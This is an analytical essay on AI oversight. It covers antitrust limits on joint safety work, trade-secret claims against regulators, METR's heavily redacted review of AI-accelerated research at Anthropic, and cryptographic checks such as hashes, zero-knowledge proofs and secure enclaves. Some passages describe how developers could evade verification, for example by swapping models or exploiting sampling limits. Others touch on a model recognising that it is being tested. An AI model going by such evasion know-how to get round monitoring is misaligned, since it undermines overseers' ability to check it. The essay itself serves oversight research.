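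The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their project can limit damages to the actual loss. If customers lost $100 million, the companies would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead thinks joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict sales, so he suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Those conditions would make abuse harder, but someone independent would have to decide whether the danger was real.

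The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, that would exempt from competition law exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. Felstead sees considerable merit in it. The exemption would clearly cover information about a jailbreak, and probably about a failed safety test. Unlike a letter, it would also stop private lawsuits. The agencies could still ask a court to halt anticompetitive conduct, but customers might get no compensation for harm already done. The bill would be safer if it also copied the 2015 cybersecurity act's ban on exchanging prices and competitive plans.

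An exemption for sharing information would be easier to justify than one for pauses, because companies can exchange warnings and still compete on price, quality and launch dates. A pause deliberately removes some of that competition, so the case for government control is stronger. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

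Felstead thinks section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind President Biden's reporting order, deserves further study. The section lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Developers would therefore need approval from an administration that had just dismissed their request as "moat-digging".

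## Commercial confidentiality against oversight

Competition law limits what developers may tell one another, but it doesn't explain why they withhold information from regulators or the public. The usual explanation is that the information is "confidential". Companies call information confidential for at least four reasons, and each is a reason to withhold it from some people but not from others.

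### Four reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Example | Who should not see it | Does it justify withholding from a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | A training method that makes models learn faster | Rivals, and so the public | Rarely |
| Security of the model | The layout of the network that holds the weights | Thieves, and anyone who might leak it to them | Sometimes, for details the regulator can't store safely |
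| Danger of the information itself | A method of breaking encryption | Attackers, including some governments | From agencies that don't need it |
| Embarrassment or liability | A safety test that the company promised and skipped | Nobody | No |

A regulator doesn't sell AI models, so it can't use a training method to take a developer's customers. The commercial danger is that officials leak the method or pass it to a rival, which is a reason for strict handling rules. Security details, such as a network plan, need more care because a thief may need only one copy from a badly protected government computer. But an inspector can often read the plan at the developer's office without taking a copy.

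Dangerous information should go only to an agency that can act on it. A cybersecurity agency may need the method behind the December cryptographic weaknesses, but an official checking compliance probably doesn't.

Embarrassment is a different reason for confidentiality because the people who would use the information against the company are customers, courts and officials doing their jobs. US companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to withhold documents on the grounds that the documents would incriminate them. They can usually withhold confidential legal advice, but not the underlying facts.

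One document often contains all four kinds of information, so a company that wants to hide a skipped test can cite a trade secret on the next page as its reason for withholding both. It helps to ask whether the company would still have withheld the passage if the result had been flattering. OpenAI accepted a rule of this kind when it agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

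### Trade secrets and the government

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret only if others could profit from it but don't know it and can't easily find it out. A recipe for training data fits this description well, and a list of failed training methods might too, since a rival could save money by not trying them. The fact that a company skipped a test fits badly, because no rival could use it to build a better model.

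The act also gives employees immunity from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover an employee who posts the same secret online.

The main limit on what the US government can do with a company's secrets comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected to the agency's plans to publish some of the data and use them to judge rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it "takes" them by disclosure. Whether disclosure counted as a taking depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

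| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Advance notice of what the agency would publish and use | No |

A government that wants to publish AI safety results should therefore say so before developers submit them. If it promises secrecy and later publishes the results, it may have to compensate the developers. Compensation is the ordinary remedy, so a developer normally can't use *Monsanto* to stop the disclosure.

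Later courts have narrowed the government's freedom to set terms. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the tobacco companies knew the terms. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court explained that *Monsanto* concerned a permit to sell hazardous pesticides, and that the government cannot treat selling an ordinary food as a privilege and demand property in return. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is arguably more like a hazardous pesticide than an ordinary food, but a developer would argue the opposite.

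xAI tried the *Monsanto* argument against California's training data law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources, the rough number of data points and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in the last days of 2025, arguing that the law took its property, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

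In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law. He thought xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to show that a high-level summary would give away anything its rivals didn't know. The decision settled only whether California could enforce the law while the case continued. A developer with a specific dataset to protect, and evidence of what the summary would reveal about it, might have a stronger case.

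### Public records requests

Anyone can use the US Freedom of Information Act to request documents that a regulator holds. Exemption 4 of the act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. For decades, most courts required a company to show that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement of genuine harm.

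This makes secrecy much easier for AI developers to defend. A company that gives test results to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a confidentiality agreement meets both conditions almost automatically, whether or not a rival could use them. Congress also amended the act in 2016 to require agencies to foresee harm from a release before refusing it. Judges disagree about what kind of harm counts when the information is commercial.

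Officials also have personal reasons to withhold information. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year, while one who withholds too much risks little more than a lawsuit against the agency. The exemptions from public disclosure don't apply to Congress, so a committee can demand documents that a journalist can't get.

### Redaction rules in the EU and California

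Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must protect the data against cyberattack and delete them when they are no longer needed. The article doesn't entitle developers to withhold trade secrets when they receive a formal demand for information.

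SB 53 lets a developer redact its published safety framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds match the first three reasons for secrecy fairly closely and don't include embarrassment. The developer must describe each redaction to the extent it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

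SB 53 lets developers make redactions without prior approval. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so a prosecutor could later compare the two, but someone would first have to suspect that the developer had removed too much. The state may share incident reports and risk summaries with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after seriously considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

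### What carmakers remove from crash reports

Since 2021, the vehicle regulator NHTSA has collected full crash reports from companies and released redacted versions to the public. The third amended version of its Standing General Order took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives companies five days to report the more serious crashes, while earlier versions required a first report within one day. It also no longer requires reports of some minor crashes involving driver assistance, such as those where the only consequence was a towed car.

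A company can ask NHTSA to treat three fields of the report as confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was operating in the conditions for which its makers designed it
- the narrative of the crash

Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three fields. Its rivals have been more open. Waymo's narratives, for instance, show who hit whom. Without the fields that Tesla removed, an outsider can count Tesla's crashes but can't tell whether a software update made them more common or whether another driver caused them.

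When the Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing information, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its system performed. Tesla has a real commercial interest in preventing that, but buyers would like the same comparison, and NHTSA needs it to decide on a recall. The argument is weaker for narratives, since companies that published theirs continued to operate and file reports. The narratives Tesla later restored mostly cleared its system, so withholding them had probably made the company look worse than it deserved.

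*Argus Leader* may still favour a company in Tesla's position even if its competitors publish their information, because the test is how the owner treats its own. Waymo has also gone to court for secrecy, and in 2022 it persuaded a California judge to let it withhold parts of its permit application from a member of the public, including how its cars handle certain emergencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles had the full application throughout.

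### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test of confidential access to a frontier developer is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

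*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR worked from records and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. The records included the dates when most employees got access to each model, which outsiders seldom learn.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and its staff didn't all agree.

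The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, which would exaggerate the later increase, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

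Confidential data improved the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would have been progressing only 1.2 times as fast as before. METR could confidently rule out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, but its other reasons for crediting AI are mostly missing from the public version.

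### Declared redactions

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. At the top of the report, METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the report lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

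METR's redaction statements let readers compare its reviews. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues worked under terms that let Anthropic veto their review, but they stated that Anthropic had made no redactions. METR's formal position was stronger in November, but readers got less of the evidence because METR had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to protect.

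When a redaction is declared, readers know that evidence is missing and how much depends on it, but they can't judge whether that evidence is any good. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

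The gaps affect the most important question, whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would stop it, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) had not seen the full report either, despite working at METR, so *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* relies on the published total. She argued that if overall progress has doubled while computing power grows at its old rate, software must be improving two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She settled on roughly ten times because new ideas also get harder to find.

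Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer, about twelve, in informal Slack polls. METR considered those polls very loose evidence, and Cotra called her own figure very uncertain. The redacted material might support or contradict her figure.

Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is mainly commercial, but it also concerns safety, because a company that believes the industry is moving too fast has grounds not to publish information that would speed it up. Either way, it is a reason to keep the information from rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

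### Two versions of the August report

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The two versions differed on whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. This matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when its overall progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

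| Source | What it stated about a factor of two |
|---|---|
| Public report, August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report, August | The central estimate is just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from the private report | One leading indicator implies 1.97 |
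| Anthropic's share prospectus, early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Progress is probably about twice as fast as before |

The public sentence agreed with the private central estimate, and the public report admitted some doubt. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in the assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. But a reader of the public version would not have guessed that the best estimate was so close to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been passed.

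In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

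A rival might learn something from the exact indicator and how Anthropic calculated it, but very little from an admission that the true figure might be above two, so commercial value is a weak reason for leaving that admission out. Embarrassment isn't an obvious motive either, since a company preparing to sell shares might want investors to know how fast it was progressing. Whoever cut the sentence may just have preferred a simpler answer. Whatever the reason, the public went without the admission from August until November.

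### Does confidential access suffice?

Developers often argue that the public doesn't need to see sensitive evidence as long as a competent outsider does. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this argument. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the evidence presented didn't establish that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's material included an internal review of the report and results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, so a reader with only the public text could hardly have done the same work.

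Confidentiality probably also made Anthropic more candid. The company seems unlikely to have shared forecasts for a future model if METR had been free to publish them. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker when the law compels disclosure. Operators of automated vehicles have to report crashes whether or not NHTSA publishes the narratives, and several have published theirs with no sign that they stopped reporting. Compelled reports can still be incomplete, but the option of confidentiality doesn't always prevent this. Cruise didn't tell NHTSA in its report that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian, even though it could have asked the agency to keep the narrative confidential.

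METR's reviews were useful to the public because METR could publish its disagreement. If a state official had read both versions of the August report under a law that kept them secret, and had decided the difference didn't matter, outsiders wouldn't have known there was a decision to question. The US government hasn't published its August 2026 testing framework, so outsiders can't even look up the rules that officials are supposed to apply under it.

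Regulators do miss things in their own files. In 2007, NHTSA staff proposed investigating why airbags in some General Motors cars failed to open, but the agency decided not to. It had access to crash reports and complaints for years without finding the defect, a faulty ignition switch. A lawyer for a dead driver's family and an engineer he had hired, who had a reason to keep looking, discovered that the company had quietly changed the switch. General Motors then recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

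Agencies may also use companies' confidential information for purposes other than oversight of those companies. The EPA wanted Monsanto's data partly to help it judge competitors' products, and an intelligence agency could exploit a software flaw that a developer had reported so that it could be fixed. A government can be a developer's regulator, customer and opponent in court at the same time, as the US government is with Anthropic.

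Officials may also have ties to one of the companies. In a 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained through its funding and oversight. She didn't allege that anyone had shared such information, but a rival of Anthropic would have reason to ask the same question before confiding in the agency.

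Information that companies give to governments can also leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and made money by trading on company results before they became public. In 2024 someone broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency kept security assessments of chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken any.

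Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR and its security consultants believe nobody obtained sensitive information, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

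When METR published this account on 31 August, its staff had been studying Anthropic's internal data for nearly three weeks. The incidents are a reason for strict security for evaluators, and perhaps for keeping the most sensitive files on the developer's own computers. They are a weaker argument for refusing access, because developers make similar mistakes. Anthropic, for example, left its draft announcement of Mythos Preview in a public data store that same March.

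Whether confidential access is enough therefore depends on what the recipient can do with it. It can be enough for a vehicle regulator deciding on a recall, because the regulator can order one and the company can challenge it in court. METR can't order anything, so its main power is to tell other people what it found, and every redaction reduces that power. Legislators deciding whether to limit AI research need more than a conclusion, because they must weigh it against objections.

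The House of Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full report is now testing how far the company will extend confidential access. In its letter of 27 November, the committee asked for either the full report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic replied with one general reason for all the redactions and called the loss of verification a trade-off that it continues to assess (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne answered that reasons not to publish the report do not justify refusing to show it to the committee in confidence (2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

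Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason concerns rival developers, and a parliamentary committee is not one. But Anthropic has some grounds to worry about disclosure. Another Commons committee compelled a businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published them in December 2018. British law protects members of Parliament from being sued for what they say in its proceedings, so a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce against them. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members read the report at its London office without taking copies.

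The committee can formally demand papers, but it has few practical ways to punish an American company that refuses. The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz has urged it to subpoena the full report.

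## Checking a claim without seeing the secret

The House of Commons committee asked for METR's full report because it wanted to weigh the evidence. A regulator sometimes needs much less, perhaps only to know whether one claim is true, such as "the model our customers use is the one the government tested". Since the developer won't hand over the weights, training data or code, and the regulator won't take the developer's word, they need a check that reveals only whether the claim is true.

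The regulator may have secrets too. For example, its test questions about nerve agents could be dangerous to share, and a developer that had seen them could train its model to do well on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of private models works only if both sides can keep their secrets.

### Committing to a model

The simplest tool is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string. A developer can publish the string to commit itself to the file without revealing it.

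Suppose a model has only three weights: 12, 5 and 9. The developer multiplies them by 7, 11 and 13, adds the results to get 256, and divides by 101. It publishes the remainder, 54. If it later changes the last weight to 8, the remainder becomes 41, so a regulator can tell that the model has changed. Many combinations of weights give 54, so nobody can work backwards from it to the originals. But this also makes the toy version useless against a dishonest developer, who could switch to the weights 1, 12 and 9 and still get 54.

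A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same output. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 probably don't change this, since one of the post-quantum standards that the companies called unaffected is built on hash functions.

A developer could publish the hash of the weights that government testers examined in March. In June, an inspector could visit the data centre, run the hash program on the weights loaded there and leave with a string of 64 characters. If that string matches the published hash, the two sets of weights are identical.

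A matching hash doesn't prove that customers are using the same model, because the developer could keep a copy on one machine for the inspector. It also doesn't cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour without changing its weights. A mismatch can be innocent, because developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. It would be better for the testers to examine the rounded version and for the developer to commit to that version.

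Hashes can also protect records. If a developer publishes the hash of an internal risk report on the day it finishes the report, a regulator that obtains the report a year later can tell whether anyone has edited it. If a record is very short, such as "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches, so the developer has to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

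### How to prove an answer came from a hidden model

An inspector in a data centre can't follow every customer's question to the machine that answers it, but a zero-knowledge proof can tie a particular answer to the committed weights. In the terms of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves a public *statement*, such as that the committed model gave this answer to this prompt. The secret *witness* consists of the weights and the numbers the model computed along the way. The proof must be *sound*, meaning that a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It must also be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the checker learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.

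A huge calculation can be checked without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The two always agree if *C* is right, and almost always differ if even one entry in *C* is wrong. When the checker picks each number in *r* from a billion possibilities, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most one in a billion. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion individual multiplications, while the check takes three million.

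In this simple check, the checker can see the matrices. A zero-knowledge system hides them behind commitments and uses random numbers to mask anything it has to reveal. The developer mustn't know *r* before it has fixed *C*, or it could choose a wrong *C* that passes. Many systems therefore calculate *r* from a hash of the commitments, so the developer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

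*NanoZK* (2026) describes how to do this for a language model, which calculates in a series of layers:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the output of each layer.
3. For each layer, it proves that the output follows from the previous layer's output and the committed weights.
4. The checker compares the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity and checks the proof for every layer. If any check fails, it rejects the answer.

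### FlashProve and the cost of proof

These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. On 2 November, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The paper suggests that such proofs could help users detect a secretly substituted model and help officials verify that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

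Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

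With one H100, a powerful AI chip, FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. But FlashProve reaches the nine-second time only when it handles many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of about 17 tokens per second for a single request, so 1,000 tokens would take about a minute.

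Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, so no company will prove every answer. A regulator could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the developer's chip time. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The regulator would have to choose the sample after the developer delivered the answers, or the developer could use the right model only for the requests it expected to prove.

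Methods that need less computation provide less secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system that took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a model with seven billion parameters. The newer method takes only milliseconds because it opens a small random part of the calculation for inspection. That part includes some of the model's weights, so repeated checks would expose more of the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations to detect changes to the model. The checker needs the weights to reproduce the fingerprints, so this method suits open models.

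FlashProve isn't ready for regulators. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than an AI agent may use on a long task. Сизов reported that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. The team proved FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

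### A true proof of the wrong statement

A valid proof may not establish what the regulator needs to know. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve proves the output of a stand-in model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial systems use floating-point numbers, which they round as they go. On long texts the two versions' outputs can diverge, and then an honest developer can't prove that an answer came from its real model.

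Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking random parts of the real calculation and allowing for rounding errors. Under the default settings, however, a developer could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect nearly the whole calculation and so fail the check. A regulator could lower the limit from 50% to 10%, but this would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work required by a factor of about 6.6. Song has produced a complete proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is far smaller than frontier models.

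A proof of a model's identity is useful because it links the model in use to tests that somebody has already run. Even a perfect proof is not evidence that the model is safe, since a developer can prove the identity of a dangerous model as easily as that of a safe one. A regulator therefore has to decide what it wants to know before asking for a proof. If the tests depended on filters and hidden instructions, the statement to be proved should cover them too.

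### Secure hardware and clean rooms

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors and AI chips can create an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code inside the enclave. An auditor compares this certificate with the published fingerprint of code that anyone can read.

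Two parties that distrust each other can use an enclave to run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Tinfoil (2026), which sells this kind of service, describes a test in which an auditor supplies the questions and the code to run them, and the developer supplies the weights. Both sides approve the code and check the certificate before sending their encrypted secrets to the enclave. The auditor receives only the results that both sides agreed to release. The code could also release a hash of the weights, so that the developer can't substitute a safer model for the test.

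OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial by staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used an open model in place of Anthropic's own and tested it on biology questions that the institute hosted. OpenMined makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

A trial in August 2026 used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI safety institute, both with unreleased questions. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that this arrangement helps prevent a developer's model from learning the test in advance, and is particularly important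 for sensitive government tests.

The trial mainly found that the arrangement works for a proprietary model. But Flash-Lite was a small model that had been on sale for more than a year, so Google risked less than it would have with an unreleased one. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so the testers relied on them to protect their questions from a company with physical access to the hardware. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on verification methods, warns that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally can't yet handle the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

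Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing keys. Song considers this a serious weakness. A chip maker has less reason than the developer to lie about the developer's model, although it may depend on that developer for large orders. Locked enclosures and tamper detectors can make physical attacks harder, but the software outside the enclave can still leak secrets. Miller reports that in November 2026 a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone used them. A reseller then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only on secure hardware.

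### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Best method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This answer came from the tested model | Zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware | Whether the tests were good enough |
| The company used only a stated amount of computing power | Audited logs, backed by power sensors | Whether it has undeclared chips |
| The model got a certain test score | Clean room or zero-knowledge proof | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether the model recognised it |
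| The training data excluded certain documents | Committed list of documents, plus a proof of training | Whether reworded copies got in |
| The company made its decision carefully | Interviews and records | Whether people told the truth |

The methods for checking test scores are the most mature. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to attest that a private model had achieved a stated result on a public dataset. A clean room also works when the test questions have to stay secret.

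Claims about computing power are harder to check because the regulator wants to know that something did not happen. A developer can prove that a thousand chips were answering customers' questions, but that proof doesn't cover another thousand in a building the developer didn't mention. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip hours and purpose of every job. They think basic logs would be too easy to cheat if a slowdown depended on them, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use could provide a rough independent check.

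A regulator checking a mostly cooperative company has a much easier job than one checking a rival government's compliance with a treaty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of trained models. Fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself.

To prove that a document was absent from the training data, a developer could hash every training document, sort the hashes and commit to the list. If the forbidden document's hash is 540, the developer can reveal that 512 and 566 are neighbours on the list, which proves that 540 isn't there. But changing one comma in the document would give it a completely different hash, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-identical copy. The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on this list and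 nothing else, which nobody has done for a frontier model. Some proofs of training, such as the one in *zkLLMPoT*, instead cover the value that the committed weights achieve on public text, which doesn't reveal what the trainer left out.

### Why decisions need human judgement

A proof system works only for statements that a computer program could check if it had the secret. A program can check whether a model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but nobody knows how to write one that can reliably determine from a company's files whether its safety committee weighed the evidence properly.

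Participants at the AViD workshop discussed letting AI analyse confidential material and release only summary results. A regulator could run such a model on the committee's minutes in a clean room, and a proof could show which model gave the verdict. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust the model's judgement, and the model would not have access to anything the members chose to leave out of the minutes.

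Cryptography can establish some facts about a committee's decision to release a system. A published hash can show that the minutes existed before the release, and digital signatures can show that they were signed with three members' keys. But a committee that signed the minutes without reading them would leave the same evidence. To help tell the difference, an interviewer can ask each member separately who objected, what would have changed their mind and when the committee last delayed a release, then compare the answers.

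After the Cruise crash, a hash could have proved that nobody had altered the video, but investigators had to question employees to learn how the company had planned to present it to regulators.
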